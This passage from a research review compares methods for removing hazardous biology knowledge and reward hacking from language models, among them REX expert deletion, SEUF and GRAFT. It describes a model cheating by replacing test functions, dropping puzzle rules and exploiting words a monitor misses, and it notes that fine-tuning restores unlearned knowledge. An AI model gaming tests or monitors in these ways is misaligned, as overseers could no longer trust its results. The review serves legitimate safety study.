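With s = 1.00 and h = 0.95, the copy would not run, but it is only 0.05 below the cutoff, so the loss is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The loss falls to zero when the gap reaches 0.1.

Finally, REX deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the experts that remain in three early layers. Jin and colleagues call this residual cleanup.

#### How much the copies held

WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and random guessing would get 25% of the answers right. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in percent.

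| Stage | WMDP-Bio with copies | WMDP-Bio without copies | MMLU with copies | MMLU without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 83.2 | | 82.4 |
| After relocation | 81.8 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| After cleanup | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| After later fine-tuning | 81.7 | 42.8 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

The main result, in the third row, is that deleting the copies lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9. MMLU ends up 5.2 points below the original model's score because the earlier steps also lowered it.

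Relocation alone, however, fell well short of isolating the knowledge. Deleting the copies before cleanup left the model at 62.9%, with about 65% of its original advantage over guessing. The remaining knowledge was in the old experts or the frozen shared parameters. The other two models, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, kept 67% and 84% of their advantage.

Jin and colleagues take the 48.4 points as direct evidence that the knowledge is stored in the copies, because putting the copies back restores it. I think the figure would be weaker evidence for this if cleanup mostly blocked knowledge that remains outside the copies.

 

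With the copies present, the router sends most hazardous tokens to them and away from the experts that cleanup changed, so knowledge stored anywhere in later layers could become usable again. The results for Intern-S2 support this reading. Its biosecurity score with the copies in place fell from 79.4% to 61.9% after cleanup, although the copies had not changed. Fine-tuning on data without life sciences then raised it to 78.6%. The gap before cleanup, 18.9 points in Qwen, is probably a better estimate of what the copies contribute.

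The term "relocation" also overstates how much moved. In four of the six runs, including the Qwen biosecurity run, the learning rate for the copies was zero, so they remained near-duplicates of existing experts while training changed the originals and the router.

As a control on Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues deleted eight random original experts per layer instead of the copies. The WMDP-Bio score stayed at 78.9%, while deleting the copies reduced it to 64.3%, and MMLU was about the same either way. The choice of experts clearly matters. But the random experts handled far less of the hazardous text, so the control doesn't show whether the drop came from losing stored knowledge or from the disruption of removing experts that the hazardous text relied on.

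#### Selective use and collateral loss

Relocation raised the copies' share of gate weight on biosecurity text from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model, and on cybersecurity text, where there was much less training data, from 15–22% to 35–47%. The copies received less gate weight on general text, but in Intern-S2 their share was still 20.2% after biosecurity training. An even share for 8 of 264 experts would be 3%, so their use is not fully selective.

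Most of the general knowledge lost after biosecurity removal was in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline. In Intern-S2, the finished model scored 68.2% on those subjects, compared with 85.8% for a model that received only the cleanup. Scores on all other subjects differed by one point. REX thus removed a good deal of ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

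The ablations, on Intern-S2 before cleanup, show what each part of the training contributed. The scores are for WMDP-Bio.

| Training | With copies | Without copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| Copies not hidden from general text | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Gradient masking only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

The full method leaves the least knowledge after deletion, and the routing losses help more than hiding the copies does. But the last column hardly changes. Compared with gradient masking alone, the full method lowered the score by 4.1 points with the copies deleted and by 4.8 with them in place. The extra mechanisms seem to have slightly reduced the whole model's knowledge without putting a larger share of it into the copies.

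#### What later fine-tuning restores

REX's clearest advantage appears after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each treated model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excluded the life sciences. Qwen's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. With a version of RMU, the best of nine unlearning baselines before fine-tuning, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the untreated model's 83.2%.

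The order of the steps matters. For the REX result, they put the copies back, fine-tuned the complete model, and then deleted the copies. They also tested the alternatives.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune with the copies, then delete them | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Delete the copies, then fine-tune | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Cleanup without REX, then fine-tune | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

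The first row applies to a developer who finishes all training before releasing the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the second row applies to them. Ordinary fine-tuning would bring Qwen back to 63.0%, about where it was before cleanup. That is still better than cleanup alone, but much less protection than a reader would expect from the headline figure. An attacker could also train on biology directly, as Shilov and colleagues did in their test.

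The 20-point gap between the first two rows for Qwen is still good evidence that removable experts can help during training. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to routing. Text related to the target goes to the copies, so the copies receive the resulting updates, and deleting the copies removes those updates too. The copies may also help through a form of absorption, in which they supply the blocked knowledge and so reduce the training pressure on the rest of the model to recover it.

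### Unlearning inside an existing expert

Another approach keeps the architecture and erases knowledge from an existing expert. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, first showed why standard unlearning works badly in mixture-of-experts models. As they trained models to fail on hazardous questions, the routers increasingly sent those questions to different experts. The loss fell partly because training damaged experts that had little to do with the subject. Freezing the routers didn't stop the shift in routing, as with other fine-tuning.

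SEUF scores every expert by its average gate weight on the unwanted text, then trains only the highest-scoring expert in the whole model and its part of the router. An added loss keeps the router selecting that expert, so that the unwanted text isn't sent to unmodified experts instead. This updates about 0.06% of the parameters. The table shows percent accuracy on hazardous questions (WMDP) and on MMLU, with RMU as the unlearning method.

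| Version | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Standard RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

SEUF preserved much more general ability than standard RMU. Choosing the right expert mattered in Qwen, but in DeepSeek a random expert produced slightly more forgetting, with a 2.4-point drop on MMLU. The changed expert probably disrupts the hidden state of any token that passes through it, so later layers can no longer use the knowledge they store. One expert in one layer is unlikely to have held nearly all of a model's hazardous knowledge, especially if it was chosen at random.

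If so, SEUF blocks knowledge, whereas REX tries to gather and delete it. Zhuang and colleagues found that optimized adversarial prompts failed to recover the forgotten answers. They did not report testing further fine-tuning, which undid most of RMU's effect in the REX experiments. REX depends on the same kind of blocking for its last 30 points in Qwen, and roughly those points came back when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the public version.

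### From knowledge to dispositions

Hazardous biology suits these methods because it has its own vocabulary, and the experts that REX copied already received about a fifth of the gate weight on such text before any training. A disposition may offer no comparable starting point, since in experiments by Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, refusing a request changed routing far less than changing its topic did.

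Behaviors can also be harder to label than topics. A classifier can recognize an article about viruses from its words, but recognizing a deceptive answer may require knowing the truth. Absorption can make up for missing labels only if the model uses the same features for the unlabeled examples as for the labeled ones.

Small leaks could also matter more for dispositions than for knowledge. A model that has lost thousands of facts needs data to relearn them, but a disposition may need only a slight change in how the model uses abilities it still has. Turner and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. If deletion removed 98% of a tendency to deceive, the remaining 2% might be enough to bring the rest back, whereas a model that lost 98% of what it learned about biology would know very little of the subject.

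Cloud and colleagues ran an early test on behavior, though not in a language model. They trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid with two kinds of target, a diamond they wanted it to reach and a ghost they didn't. Most episodes were unsupervised, meaning the training signal did not depend on which target the agent reached, and the agent could see whether an episode was supervised. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts in supervised episodes and go to nearby ones in unsupervised episodes.

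They then gave the agent two experts and a gating network. When they knew which target the agent had reached, they let only the corresponding expert learn and trained the gate to select it. Afterwards they ran the diamond expert alone. With 5% of targets supervised, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision, and it went to diamonds even when unsupervised. The training did separate the two behaviors, but going to a diamond and going to a ghost are about as distinct as behaviors can be.

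#### Removing reward hacking

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied reward hacking, a disposition that worries safety researchers. It means earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend. They gave Qwen3-8B, a dense model, arithmetic puzzles to solve in code and a test function that checks the answer. The model had to return both its solution and the test function, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, dropping one of the rules, or substituting an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

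The GRAFT method freezes the model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flags an answer, only the deletable set learns from it, at double strength. Both sets learn from all other answers, including any cheating the monitor missed. At the same time, the model trains on ordinary programming problems with the deletable set switched off, so that it learns to work without those neurons.

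Without a countermeasure, the model learned to cheat on most puzzles. When Ward and colleagues subtracted reward for answers the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but dropped a rule in about 26% of its answers, a form of cheating the monitor could not detect. With GRAFT, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the second set of neurons reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model with those neurons deleted still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When Ward and colleagues skipped the masking but deleted the same neurons, the model cheated about 22% of the time, so the separation came from the masks.

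This experiment tested absorption only partly, because the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common in GRAFT's training. Ward and colleagues tested absorption more directly in six simple environments with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". When flagged answers were penalized, the model learned to write "indeed" constantly. GRAFT avoided this kind of exploitation in all six environments, but in these tests its practice runs with the deletable set switched off also penalized flagged answers.

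They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on stronger models' coding transcripts, some of which contained reward hacking. With GRAFT, the model never hacked, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts.

GRAFT removes a learned disposition almost cleanly without expert routing, at least on the tasks Ward and colleagues tested. Both sets of neurons run on every token, and the monitor's labels determine what each set learns. With removable experts instead, the router would also have to send cheating and honest answers to different experts.
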